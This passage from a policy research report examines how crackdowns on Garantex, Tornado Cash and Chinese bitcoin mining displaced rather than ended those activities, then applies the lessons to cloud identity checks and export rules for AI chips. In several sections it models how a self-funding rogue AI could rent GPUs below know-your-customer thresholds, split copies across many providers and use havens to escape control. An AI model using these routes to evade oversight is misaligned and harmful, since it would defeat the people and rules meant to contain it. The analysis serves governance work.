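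The second service, MKAN Coin, swapped cryptocurrency for cash. It operated through Telegram from Dubai and had branches in countries including Kyrgyzstan, Spain, Brazil, Thailand and Georgia. Leaked documents tied the brand to a former Garantex chief executive. Exved was doing business at least five months before police closed Garantex, so it was already available as a replacement. That doesn't quite fit the description by Kristine Baghdasaryan, who led the investigation, of the whole network as a hydra that grows a new head whenever regulators cut one off. When a government plans a restriction, some of the escape routes it will face already exist, and it can look for them in advance.

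24 Канал's *Санкційна петля затягнулася* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that over $100 billion passed through the A7A5 token in its first year. It cites a July 2026 Elliptic analysis, which found that average daily volume had fallen 96% from its peak a year earlier. Sanctions by the United States, Britain and the EU on the businesses around the token contributed to the fall. So did Russia's central bank, which had long opposed the use of cryptocurrency inside the country and in late 2025 tightened control over buying A7A5 with bank cards, the main method for ordinary users. Grinex also stopped accepting card payments in April 2026.

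That same month, Grinex suspended its operations after a fairly small theft of about $13.7 million, roughly half of what the authorities had frozen at Garantex. The A7A5 token was designed to be out of reach of Western companies, but that had left it dependent on Grinex, the only exchange where people could easily trade it in large amounts.

The payments themselves may have fallen by less than 96%, because some of the business that left the token may have moved to paper invoices and bank transfers. A7 also runs a payment network that relies on "subagents", firms in third countries that use false trade documents to make payments for sanctioned parties look like ordinary commerce. The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor’s Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026) reports that more than $17 billion went through these firms between January 2025 and June 2026. A7 claims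 a much larger total of 7.5 trillion rubles ($89.5 billion) for its network as of January 2026, but it has an obvious interest in looking successful. In October 2026, the United States imposed new sanctions on A7, this time as a transnational criminal organization, and proposed banning certain transfers that involve its subagents.

### The exchanges that filled the gap

Some of Garantex's business went to competitors. TRM Labs saw trading rise at two other exchanges, ABCeX and Rapira, after Garantex closed, according to a summary posted by the exchange MEXC. Elliptic's 2026 report on Russia-linked services includes both, along with Aifory Pro, which exchanges cash for cryptocurrency in Moscow, Dubai and Turkey. Crowdfund Insider's *Blockchain Analytics Firm Elliptic Exposes Ongoing Russia-Linked Crypto Services Driving Sanctions Evasion* describes these platforms as either unsanctioned or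 only recently sanctioned.

Aifory Pro also sells virtual payment cards that customers load with USDT. It promotes them as a way for Russians to pay for foreign services that are closed to them, including Airbnb and ChatGPT. A payment service that developed around financial sanctions was therefore already selling access to a restricted AI system as a side business.

Russia has not been entirely safe for these businesses. Its authorities reportedly raided Rapira's Moscow office in late 2025 because they suspected the exchange of helping people move capital to Dubai. The raid, like the central bank's limits on A7A5, had nothing to do with enforcing Western sanctions. Russia objected to the exchanges letting money out, though it tolerated them when they helped bring in imports. A haven's government may therefore restrict an activity for its own reasons, and a rogue AI operating there might give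 it stronger reasons than capital flight does.

Changing a company's name can be a much simpler way to evade a regulator than building a new exchange. Cryptomus, a payment processor registered in Canada, lets online sellers accept cryptocurrency. In October 2025, Canada's financial intelligence agency fined it about C$177 million after finding failures that included not reporting more than 1,000 suspicious transactions in one month. Cryptomus then renamed itself Heleket.

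Renaming is about the easiest form of displacement, because the company doesn't need new customers, software or premises. A new name can fool a bank or a seller who checks names against a list, but it should not fool a tracing firm that follows the company's crypto addresses, unless the company changes those too, as Garantex did. A fine is a weaker measure than a seizure, since the company can keep operating whether or not it pays.

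### How much moved, and what was lost

A rough comparison suggests that most of Garantex's business survived its closure. At its earlier average of $1.7 billion a month, Garantex would have handled about $8.5 billion in the five months between the seizure and the August designations. By then, A7A5 had processed over $9.3 billion. This doesn't mean the leakage rate was above 100%, because A7A5 also served companies that may never have used Garantex, and its volume counts the same token each time it changes hands. The figure also leaves out customers who moved to ABCeX or Rapira. The evidence is consistent with a high leakage rate in the first few months but is too crude to give a precise one.

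The successors have been less durable than the original. The table shows how long each service kept operating after the United States first sanctioned it or, for A7A5, its creator.

| Service | In operation from | First US designation | What stopped or shrank it | Time after designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garantex | 2019 | April 2022 | Police seizure, March 2025 | 35 months |
| Grinex | Early 2025 | August 2025 | Suspension after a theft, April 2026 | 8 months |
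| A7A5 | January 2025 | August 2025 | Volume 96% below its peak by July 2026 | 11 months |

Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and sanctions were only part of the reason for the last two failures. Still, each move left customers or operators worse off. Customers went from a dollar token accepted worldwide to a ruble token with one good market, then lost that market after about a year. Garantex's operators lost their servers and web addresses and could no longer travel safely.

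Whether this reduced crime is a separate question, because crime made up a small part of Garantex's volume. Wiltse traces at least $1.3 billion of the $96 billion, about 1.4%, to ransomware crews, darknet sellers and sanctioned oligarchs. The true share is probably higher, since investigators can count only what they trace. Much larger figures for "illicit" volume are common because of how the tracing firms define the word. A Chainalysis spokesperson said in *Crypto crime hits record $20B in 2022, report shows* that the firm labels every wallet of a sanctioned entity illicit. If a Moscow resident bought the same amount of cryptocurrency from Garantex the day before the designation and the day after, only the second purchase would count as illicit. By this measure, transactions associated with sanctioned entities rose more than 100,000-fold in 2022, although Chainalysis thought most of Garantex's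 activity was probably just Russians using a Russian exchange.

The same problem affects later totals. TRM Labs linked most of about $158 billion in sanctions-related volume in 2025 to Russia. PISM's *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia* notes that the figure was high partly because governments had newly sanctioned the A7 network and analysts had become better at identifying its addresses. A government that judged its restrictions by such totals could think they were failing only because it had sanctioned more companies.

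Ransomware was a small part of Garantex's business, but Garantex was important to ransomware operators. According to Chainalysis, the exchange received $931,000 from ransomware addresses in the 60 days before its designation. This was less than 0.1% of its inflows, but 11.6% of all the money those addresses sent. Garantex chose to keep this business, even though it had so many ordinary customers that dropping it would have cost almost nothing.

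There is some evidence that sanctions hurt this smaller group. Chainalysis compared criminal businesses' revenue with an estimate of what they would have earned if governments had not sanctioned the money launderers they used. The group it called cybercriminal administrators earned about $750,000 less on average, while shops selling stolen data and similar goods earned nearly $5,000 more. The estimate covers several sanctioned services, including one that police shut down at the same time, so Garantex's designation may have contributed little to it. Blockworks reports that the disruption may have been temporary.

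A rogue AI would resemble the ransomware gangs more than the ordinary Russian customers, because it would be a tiny part of any exchange's business and would have to pay suppliers in many countries. It would also need much less money. The smaller of the two American exchanges in the indictment unknowingly handled $5.5 million in transactions with Garantex over two years, averaging about $1,500 each. That much money would run about 630 copies of a cheap model continuously for a year, at the $168 a week per copy that Qu and colleagues' figures imply.

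## Why did some crackdowns shrink an activity while others only moved it?

In 2022, the United States sanctioned three large cryptocurrency services that criminals used. Chainalysis compared the money flowing into each service before and after the sanctions. Blockworks reports that inflows to the exchange Garantex doubled, while inflows to the darknet market Hydra dropped to zero. Inflows to Tornado Cash, a "mixer" that hides where cryptocurrency came from, fell 68% in 30 days.

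The United States sanctioned Garantex and Hydra on the same day. Hydra closed because German police had seized its servers a few hours earlier, according to CryptoSlate's *Sanctions caused cybercriminals to lose $15M in potential revenue in 2 months*. Chainalysis concluded that sanctions can work extremely well when a service's key operations are in a cooperative country, though the seizure would have closed Hydra even without sanctions.

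Hydra's inflows fell to zero because the market closed, but its drug dealers may have kept selling at another market. Chainalysis's comparison would not have counted the payments they received there. They also had less reason than most to give up, since much of Hydra's business was already illicit. In the two months before the crackdown, about 68% of its inflows came from illicit addresses, compared with 34% at Tornado Cash and 6% at Garantex.

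The comparison is also limited because it measures each service only against its own past, over a few weeks or months, and a single event can distort that baseline. Money from one theft, the June 2022 Harmony Bridge hack, made up about 22% of everything Tornado Cash received in the 60 days before its designation. Later research on Tornado Cash covers a much longer period and gives a better idea of where its users went.

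### Tornado Cash, a service with no operator

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run software as well as record payments. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later, the user proves they know the code and withdraws the same amount to a new address. If 1,000 people have deposits in the pool, an observer can't tell which of them made the withdrawal.

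In 2020 the developers gave up their ability to change the programs, so authorities could not shut the service down by arresting an operator. The United States sanctioned it anyway on August 8, 2022, saying it had been used to launder more than $7 billion.

Use of the mixer fell sharply after the designation, although estimates of the fall differ. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that daily deposits fell by about 83% in the first eight weeks. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) measured a fall of more than 90% within a month on Ethereum and two other blockchains. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the mixer's weekly transactions on Ethereum were 72% lower after the designation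 than before it, using data from January 2020 to December 2023. This figure is lower partly because the baseline includes 2020, when the mixer was new and had few users.

Cryptocurrency prices also fell in 2022, but that explains very little of the drop in Tornado Cash's dollar volume after the sanctions. *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, an analysis by the blockchain data company Bitquery, shows that users deposited about 610,000 ether in the second quarter of 2022, just before the sanctions, and 91,000 a year later. That is a fall of 85% in ether, compared with 88% in dollars. Use of the mixer was not already declining, since the quarter before the sanctions had been its busiest up to then.

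### How people stopped using software that still worked

The mixer's programs kept running, but most people had reached them through websites and companies that could be sanctioned. The main websites went offline, popular wallet apps blocked access, and some exchanges refused money that had passed through the mixer. Dutch authorities arrested a developer within days. Many users also relied on relayers, middlemen who submit a withdrawal for a fee so the new address doesn't need to hold money already. According to Bitquery, seven of the ten largest relayers never came back.

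The businesses that add transactions to the blockchain had to decide whether to process Tornado Cash payments. Ethermine, which had processed the most, stopped. Others continued, and Brownworth and colleagues found that the share of blocks (batches of transactions) containing Tornado Cash payments generally rose after the designation. Earlier research they cite found that the sanctions delayed payments by only seconds. The researchers attribute the decision to continue to principle and to doubts about whether the sanctions applied to these businesses. Money wasn't the reason, because blocks with Tornado Cash payments tended to earn lower fees.

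Tornado Cash came to depend on very few of the firms that assemble blockchain blocks. After a court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, several large firms began to leave out Tornado Cash payments. Two firms then assembled more than half of the blocks that still included them. A service with no operator may still have chokepoints, although these are harder to identify in advance.

Moving to another blockchain did little to help Tornado Cash users avoid the crackdown. Activity fell almost as much on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which have weaker ties to the United States, as it did on Ethereum. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that the same wallet apps serve all three blockchains and apply the same restrictions to each, which would explain the similar declines. They conclude that jurisdictional arbitrage is harder in practice than in theory.

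### Where the mixer's users went

In the first weeks after the sanctions on Tornado Cash, hardly anyone seems to have moved to a rival mixer. One competitor had almost no deposits in July 2022 and only slightly more in August. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026), a longer study for the University of Cambridge, counted transactions at all the main mixers on Ethereum. Their average daily total fell by 48% after the sanctions, while transactions at the main version of Tornado Cash fell by 97%.

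These figures imply that the leakage rate on Ethereum's main network was below roughly 50%, assuming that both percentages cover the same period. If Tornado Cash had been the only mixer beforehand, rivals would have gained about 49 transactions for every 97 it lost. It already had competitors, so the true rate must have been lower. The count leaves out cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, which handled nearly half of all mixer volume by 2025. It also leaves out Bitcoin mixers and services that move money between blockchains. Cristodaro and colleagues acknowledge that the true displacement is unknown.

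Many of those who did switch chose a stricter service. Railgun, which checks deposits against lists of stolen and sanctioned funds and rejects matches, grew from 13% of mixer transactions in 2022 to about 70% in 2025. These users wanted privacy, but they also wanted exchanges to accept their money afterwards. Their choice was close to the opposite of regulatory arbitrage, and it was possible only because somebody had built a service that offered both.

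Wu and Bear conclude that legitimate users left Tornado Cash while criminals adapted. The share of depositors whose money came from a mainstream exchange fell from about 14% to under 3%, and one study found that attackers still used the mixer in 78% of security incidents on Ethereum up to mid-2025. Chainalysis similarly found, according to Fintech News, that inflows fell from almost every type of user except scammers and other mixers.

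But criminals also used it much less. TRM Labs' *Tornado Cash Volume Dramatically Reduced Post Sanctions* compares February to July 2022 with the same months of 2023. Total inflows fell by about 85%, from $2.8 billion to $425 million, and illicit volume fell by about 77%. If 70% of the earlier volume was lawful, as a Federal Reserve study estimated, then lawful volume fell by about 88%. On that estimate, lawful use fell more than illicit use, but the gap is smaller than Wu and Bear's summary suggests.

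Even the 77% fall is hard to interpret. In the first half of 2022, thieves stole an exceptional $625 million from a service called Ronin Bridge and sent hundreds of millions of dollars through Tornado Cash, so illicit volume would probably have fallen the next year even without sanctions. North Korean hackers, who had been major users, also moved to other mixers such as Sinbad. The United States later sanctioned Sinbad too, and by 2025 the most capable criminals had mostly given up mixers for other methods.

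### After the sanctions ended

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, after an appeals court ruled that software nobody can change isn't property that the government can block. Cristodaro and colleagues, whose data end three months later, saw no substantial recovery. But Bitquery, which followed the Ethereum version until August 2026, found that deposits rose 69% in April 2025, the first full month after the delisting, and that July 2026 was the busiest month in the mixer's history.

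The record is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly two-thirds of that month's deposits were of the smallest size, 0.1 ether, and together they carried less than 1% of the money. About a third fewer wallets use the mixer than before the sanctions, and the 100 largest now supply 42% of the ether, up from 24%. Ordinary users had been slow to return even when it was legal. The restriction stopped affecting the heaviest users soon after it ended.

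### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for moving AI hardware out of a country that restricts it, because it depends on physical machines and large amounts of electricity, whereas a mixer is software that can be copied for free. Miners compete to solve puzzles using specialized computers, and the winners receive new bitcoins.

China announced a ban on mining in May 2021 and cracked down in June. The global computing power devoted to mining fell by 38% that month, roughly China's share at the time, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). Global computing power had almost fully recovered by late December and reached a new record in February 2022. The table shows where miners reported their machines were located.

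| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

Some mining machines moved from China to Kazakhstan. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of processors crossing the border, and a boom in second-hand machines that their owners could no longer legally use in China.

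Mining is unusually prone to displacement because of how miners are paid. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains that the network pays out the same total reward however many machines take part, so when some miners stop, the rest receive larger shares. With 38% of the computing power gone, each remaining machine would earn about 61% more bitcoin once the network had adjusted. The ban therefore made mining abroad more profitable, and total computing power was likely to recover unless the ban permanently lowered the price of bitcoin.

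The recovery doesn't prove that the leakage rate was near 100%, because some of the new machines abroad would have started up without the ban. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China's share had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, while the American share had quadrupled. The price of bitcoin also roughly doubled between July and November 2021, which would have attracted new miners anyway.

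### The miners who never left

The Chinese figures in the table are suspicious because China's reported share jumped from zero in July and August 2021 to 22% in September. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), this was too fast for miners to have found or built hidden sites on that scale. More likely, many miners had kept working in China while making their internet connections appear to come from elsewhere, and stopped doing so as they became less afraid of being caught.

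The figures come from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. The pools that supplied the data covered only about 37% of the network in mid-2021, and they inferred each miner's location from an internet address, which is easy to fake. Germany and Ireland each appeared to have more than 4% of the world's mining in August 2021, although the researchers knew of little or no real activity there.

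Some operators who seemed to have moved abroad had therefore stayed and evaded the crackdown. A government that relied on such data would have thought the machines were abroad and asked foreign governments for help, when it needed to search warehouses in its own country. Rented AI computing could create the same confusion, because a customer's apparent location is poor evidence of where the hardware is.

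Mining has persisted in China, although it is still banned. In a Reuters report reprinted by GulfBase (2025), two tracking firms put the country's share in late 2025 at 14% and 15–20%. Miners in Xinjiang use cheap electricity that the region can't send elsewhere, and some local governments had built more data centers than they needed. Canaan, a maker of mining machines, earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022. Enforcement seems to have weakened where local officials and businesses had something to gain.

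The ban reduced mining inside China, at least for several years. If it was meant to reduce bitcoin's environmental damage worldwide, it probably failed, and research cited by the Cambridge Centre suggests that it made the damage worse. Before the ban, many Chinese miners moved each rainy season to Sichuan, where hydropower was plentiful. A displaced machine could do more harm if it ran on dirtier electricity after the move.

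### What separates the cases

Four conditions could explain why some crackdowns shrank an activity and others only moved it: whether authorities can reach the operator or its servers, whether users value contact with the legal economy, whether a state protects the service, and whether substitutes have spare capacity. The table shows these conditions for each case, with separate entries for Garantex's designation and its later seizure.

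| Case | Operator or hardware within reach? | Users value the legal economy? | Protected by a state? | Substitutes with room? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra, 2022 | Yes, servers in Germany | Mostly not | Not where its servers were | Unknown | Market closed, sellers' movements unknown |
| Tornado Cash, 2022 | Only websites and middlemen | Many did | No | Some | Use fell by 70–90%, with partial displacement |
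| Garantex, designation in 2022 | Not immediately | Mostly not abroad | Yes, Russia | Not needed | Business grew |
| Garantex, seizure in 2025 | Yes, servers in Germany and Finland | Mostly not abroad | Yes, Russia | Yes, already running | Much of the business moved |
| Chinese mining, 2021 | Yes | Varied | Not by Beijing | Yes, mainly in the United States | Global total recovered in six months |

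Five episodes are too few to test four conditions properly, especially since the episodes differ in many other ways, but they are enough to cast doubt on some simple explanations.

Authorities' reach, meaning their ability to seize servers or arrest an operator, explains whether they can close a particular service, but not whether the activity stops. China had complete legal authority over its miners, yet it lost some to other countries and failed to find others. Tornado Cash lost most of its use even though no government could reach its programs. Reach can also take years to establish, as it did with Garantex.

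**Contact with the legal economy.** The best evidence for this condition comes from comparing Tornado Cash users with each other, because they all used the same service under the same sanctions. Users who got their money from mainstream exchanges almost disappeared, and the pools that took the largest deposits shrank most. Those users and the large depositors probably had more to lose than the average user, while Garantex's Russian customers had much less to lose.

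This condition helps explain which customers would leave a restricted AI service. With a rogue AI, it applies mainly to the AI's suppliers. Sanctions could not deter Tornado Cash itself, but most of its large relayers quit.

Comparing Garantex with Hydra can't show how much a protective state matters. Both served Russians and were designated on the same day, but German police also seized Hydra's servers that day and not Garantex's, so the effect of Russia's protection can't be separated from that of the seizure. In the mining case, the activity didn't need protection from a hostile or lawless state. The country that gained the most was the United States, which had no objection to mining, and several American states had passed laws to attract miners. After an AI incident, a friendly country with milder rules could be a more important haven than a hostile one.

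Conditions can also worsen in the country an activity moves to. The computing power of Kazakhstan's miners peaked in October 2021, four months after the Chinese crackdown. Power cuts and an internet shutdown then forced miners to suspend work, and the government raised their taxes and began to pursue unregistered operations.

**Spare capacity.** Kazakhstan is also the clearest example of a haven that was too small, because its power grid could not support all the newcomers. The United States had enough electricity and sites to absorb many more. A mixer's capacity depends on how many people use it, because a large deposit stands out when there are few others. That may be why Tornado Cash's rivals gained so little at first. The evidence for this factor is the weakest of the four because none of these studies measured spare capacity before the crackdown. They inferred it from where the activity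 went, so they can't show that capacity predicts displacement.

The contrast between mixing and mining suggests that the outcome also depends on whether each departure makes the activity more or less attractive to those who remain. When people left Tornado Cash, the remaining users had less privacy because the crowd was smaller, which gave them a reason to leave too and made the restriction more effective. When miners in China shut down, miners elsewhere earned more, which encouraged them to replace the lost capacity.

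Renting out AI hardware probably falls between the two. If regulated companies turn away many customers, those customers will bid up prices in havens and draw in more machines, as happened with mining. But a rule that excludes only a few suspicious renters would barely affect prices, so it would give owners little reason to add machines in havens.

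## Can identity checks on cloud computing be avoided by renting abroad?

Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. They proposed a duty modeled on the one banks have.

### How customer identification would work

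The duty would fall on anyone who provides large amounts of computing, mostly cloud companies, and would apply once the total number of calculations a customer buys passed a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold of roughly the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached that level in 2023. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they could work out a customer's total without looking at its code or data.

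A customer approaching the threshold would have to provide proof of incorporation, the names of its directors, identity details for anyone who controls it or owns at least 25%, and a general description of how it plans to use the computing. The provider would check these against government registries, keep records and watch for unexpected changes in use. It would report customers who fit a high-risk profile, for example because they appear on a sanctions list, can't explain their funding or want far more computing than today's best models need.

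Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They think providers can usually tell from technical data whether a customer is training a model or running one. After an incident, the provider's records could help investigators trace a system to whoever started it, and the provider could shut down a program that behaves like a computer worm.

The people who proposed these checks also worried that customers could switch to providers in other countries. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American clouds, partly because Chinese customers might find computing elsewhere. American providers would then lose the ability to see how much those customers use and to cut off their access at any time. Heim and colleagues thought their scheme would succeed only if many countries adopted it, since AI work could otherwise move to places with less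 oversight.

Customers could also avoid the checks without renting abroad by dividing their orders. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers broke up their payments to stay below the threshold. An AI developer could likewise spread a project over several accounts or providers. Providers would have to compare their records to notice this, and American antitrust law may restrict such comparisons.

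### The law in late 2026

The United States came closest to adopting such a scheme in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule under President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The rule would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. President Trump revoked the order a year later, and the requirement does not seem to have taken effect. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act that would allow but not require providers to report suspected misuse, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This suggests that reporting was not already compulsory.

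The European Union's AI Act puts its main duties on the companies that develop models and does not require cloud companies to identify everyone who rents a GPU. Britain has no such requirement either. China already requires many internet services to verify their users' real names, but it designed that rule to police the internet, not to control AI.

The strictest American rule on rented computing is an export control that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it, says it should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip restrictions. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing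 to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Operators can't avoid it by splitting a customer's computing across several connected sites, because linked data centers count as one. They also can't buy chips for local customers and later switch to Chinese customers without a license. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license by February 17, 2027.

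The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department may penalize countries that tolerate evasion, including with import restrictions.

Congress is considering further measures. The Remote Access Security Act, which would write control of remote access into law, was still before the Senate in mid-November (Morales, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, 2026). The Chip Security Act would require a way of verifying where exported chips are. Rehman's main complaint in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) is that owners could hide chips before a scheduled inspection. A more basic limitation is that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using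 it.

### How Chinese companies rented chips they could not buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for four years it mostly controlled where the chips went rather than who used them. An investor quoted in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) gave the example of chips in Malaysia that are "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

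The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, moved training of their latest language models to countries such as Singapore and Malaysia after Washington tightened its controls in April 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarized by TechSpot. A White House adviser said in 2026 that Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. By November, Moonshot was reportedly also looking for capacity at small European cloud companies (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

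Chinese companies could also have rented chips in the United States, and some probably did. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, suggests that they preferred third countries because American authorities can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. If so, they rented elsewhere to avoid scrutiny as much as to avoid a legal restriction.

China rents a large but uncertain amount of computing power abroad. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites an estimate that China rents 23% of its computing power abroad, and puts two-thirds of its overseas demand in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Together, these figures imply that China rents the equivalent of about 640,000 H100s abroad.

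That is close to the bottom of the range of 670,000 to 9 million in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* The top of that range is hard to believe, since it is almost twice ChinaTalk's highest estimate for all of China's computing. The range is so wide because cloud companies don't publish the figure or, as far as the paper's author knows, give it to the US government, and a basic reporting requirement would have settled the matter years ago.

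We can't calculate a leakage rate from these numbers, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the export controls. ChinaTalk estimated that China had access to about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents supplied by the leading chip designers. This seems low for a country with several of the world's best AI developers, so the controls probably reduced its supply, even counting rented chips.

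Renting was also only one way around the controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China itself. Part of their evidence is that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary machines. Some of the smuggled chips may be for rent too. According to Stan's *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (2026), Bloomberg obtained documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers inside China with Nvidia's banned B300 chips, though Moonshot disputes them.

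### What happened when the gap closed

The American government knew about the rentals long before it acted. A member of Congress introduced a bill against them in July 2023. Carnegie noted in May 2026 that BIS could already have restricted foreign clouds through conditions on chip export licenses but had not. BIS began mapping the rentals in August, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. The rule followed in November, days after a scandal linking Nvidia's chief executive to a former executive of Megaspeed. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes Megaspeed as a Singapore data center company suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to American chips.

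Chinese companies anticipated the restriction and tried to rent more Nvidia chips abroad before it began. A Reuters story in The Business Times, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), appeared a week before the rule took effect. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) adds that the story relied on three unnamed people, who said that some companies had asked data centers to reserve capacity and that smaller labs were considering doing the same.

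Suppliers and lenders then reacted faster than the law required. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had already set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese business. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders, and that banks paused loans for related projects. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or canceled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of its research, *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

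After the rule, sellers put thousands of B300 chips up for resale, and a vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians (Stan, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, 2026). Meanwhile, Asian data centers looked for American customers to replace their Chinese ones, and the price of renting a B300 fell (Stan, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, 2026).

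The fall in prices is a problem for using such rules against a rogue AI, because a self-funding AI that rents a few GPUs would have more money left over to start copies. When China expelled its bitcoin miners, mining became more profitable everywhere else. Under this rule, data centers lost their biggest tenants, so computing became cheaper for everyone the rule doesn't cover. But these prices are from the rule's first weeks, before the license deadline, and may recover once the data centers find new tenants.

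### Why a rogue AI is a different kind of customer

The Chinese rentals show that large, well-funded customers will find a gap in the law within months and that a government may take years to close it. But these companies had no need to hide, so their rentals are not evidence that companies can defeat identity checks by going abroad. ByteDance could give a Malaysian data center its real name, list its directors and sign a multi-year contract.

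A rogue AI, by contrast, can't easily give a name that passes an identity check, but it needs very little computing. Based on Qu and colleagues' figures, running one copy of a cheap model costs $168 a week. At that rate, the $50 million spent training GPT-4 would run about 5,700 copies for a year. The small open-weight model that copied itself in Air and colleagues' tests needed only one data-center GPU, so a single site could host hundreds of copies without reaching the threshold in the November rule. That rule wouldn't apply to them anyway, because a rogue AI has no headquarters in China.

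| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Trigger | Effect on someone renting one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Proposal | About as much computing as GPT-4's training | None |
| Commerce Department rule of January 2024 | Apparently never in force | Any foreign customer (reporting only for highly capable models) | Identification, if the renter is foreign |
| Cloud Security Act | Bill | The provider's own suspicions | A voluntary report at most |
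| Export rule of November 2026 | In force | Computing equal to about 760 H100s for companies from listed countries | None |

Dividing an order into small pieces is also much easier for a rogue AI than for a company training a model. Training a leading model requires thousands of chips with fast connections between them, and Egan and Heim suggest that providers could use those connections to recognize such training. Copies of a finished model don't need to be in the same building or even the same country, so they can run on chips rented from 50 providers without losing any speed.

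Egan and Heim address this danger in a footnote, where they imagine an AI model seeking more computing to copy itself and say that providers should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities. But their scheme's threshold would exempt nearly all such customers, and they deliberately left the computing used to run models out of their discussion.

Banks identify every account holder, however little money is in the account, and apply the $10,000 threshold only to reports. The computing proposals mostly use one high threshold for both identification and reporting. A rule meant to stop a rogue AI would need to separate the two, with a simple identity check for anyone renting a GPU and a fuller investigation of large customers. The American proposal of 2024 came closest, since it would have required providers to identify foreign customers of any size. Providers might have had to check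 domestic customers too, because they can't tell who is foreign without asking everybody.

Egan and Heim rejected a low threshold because it would burden the industry and produce more information than the government could use. Excess information is more of a problem with reports than with identity checks, whose results can stay with the provider until investigators need them. The expense is a more serious problem, since complying with rules on financial crime cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Identity checks would also require customers to give up some privacy, even a student who wants a GPU for an afternoon.

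Even if identity checks covered every customer, they would only work where governments require them or providers choose to run them. Cloud companies headquartered in the US hold about 80% of the world's advanced AI computing, which leaves the equivalent of about 4 million H100s elsewhere. Much of that is not for rent to strangers, but a thousandth of it would be equivalent to 4,000 H100s. That would be ample for a rogue AI with a few hundred copies, though it would seriously constrain a Chinese developer training a leading model.

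### What foreign clouds depend on

Foreign clouds are less independent of the United States than their location suggests, because most need American chips. The November rule applies to those chips wherever they are, even inside a server that a foreign company built. Nvidia and the server makers can also cut off a customer only because they fear breaking the law, as they seem to have done in Southeast Asia.

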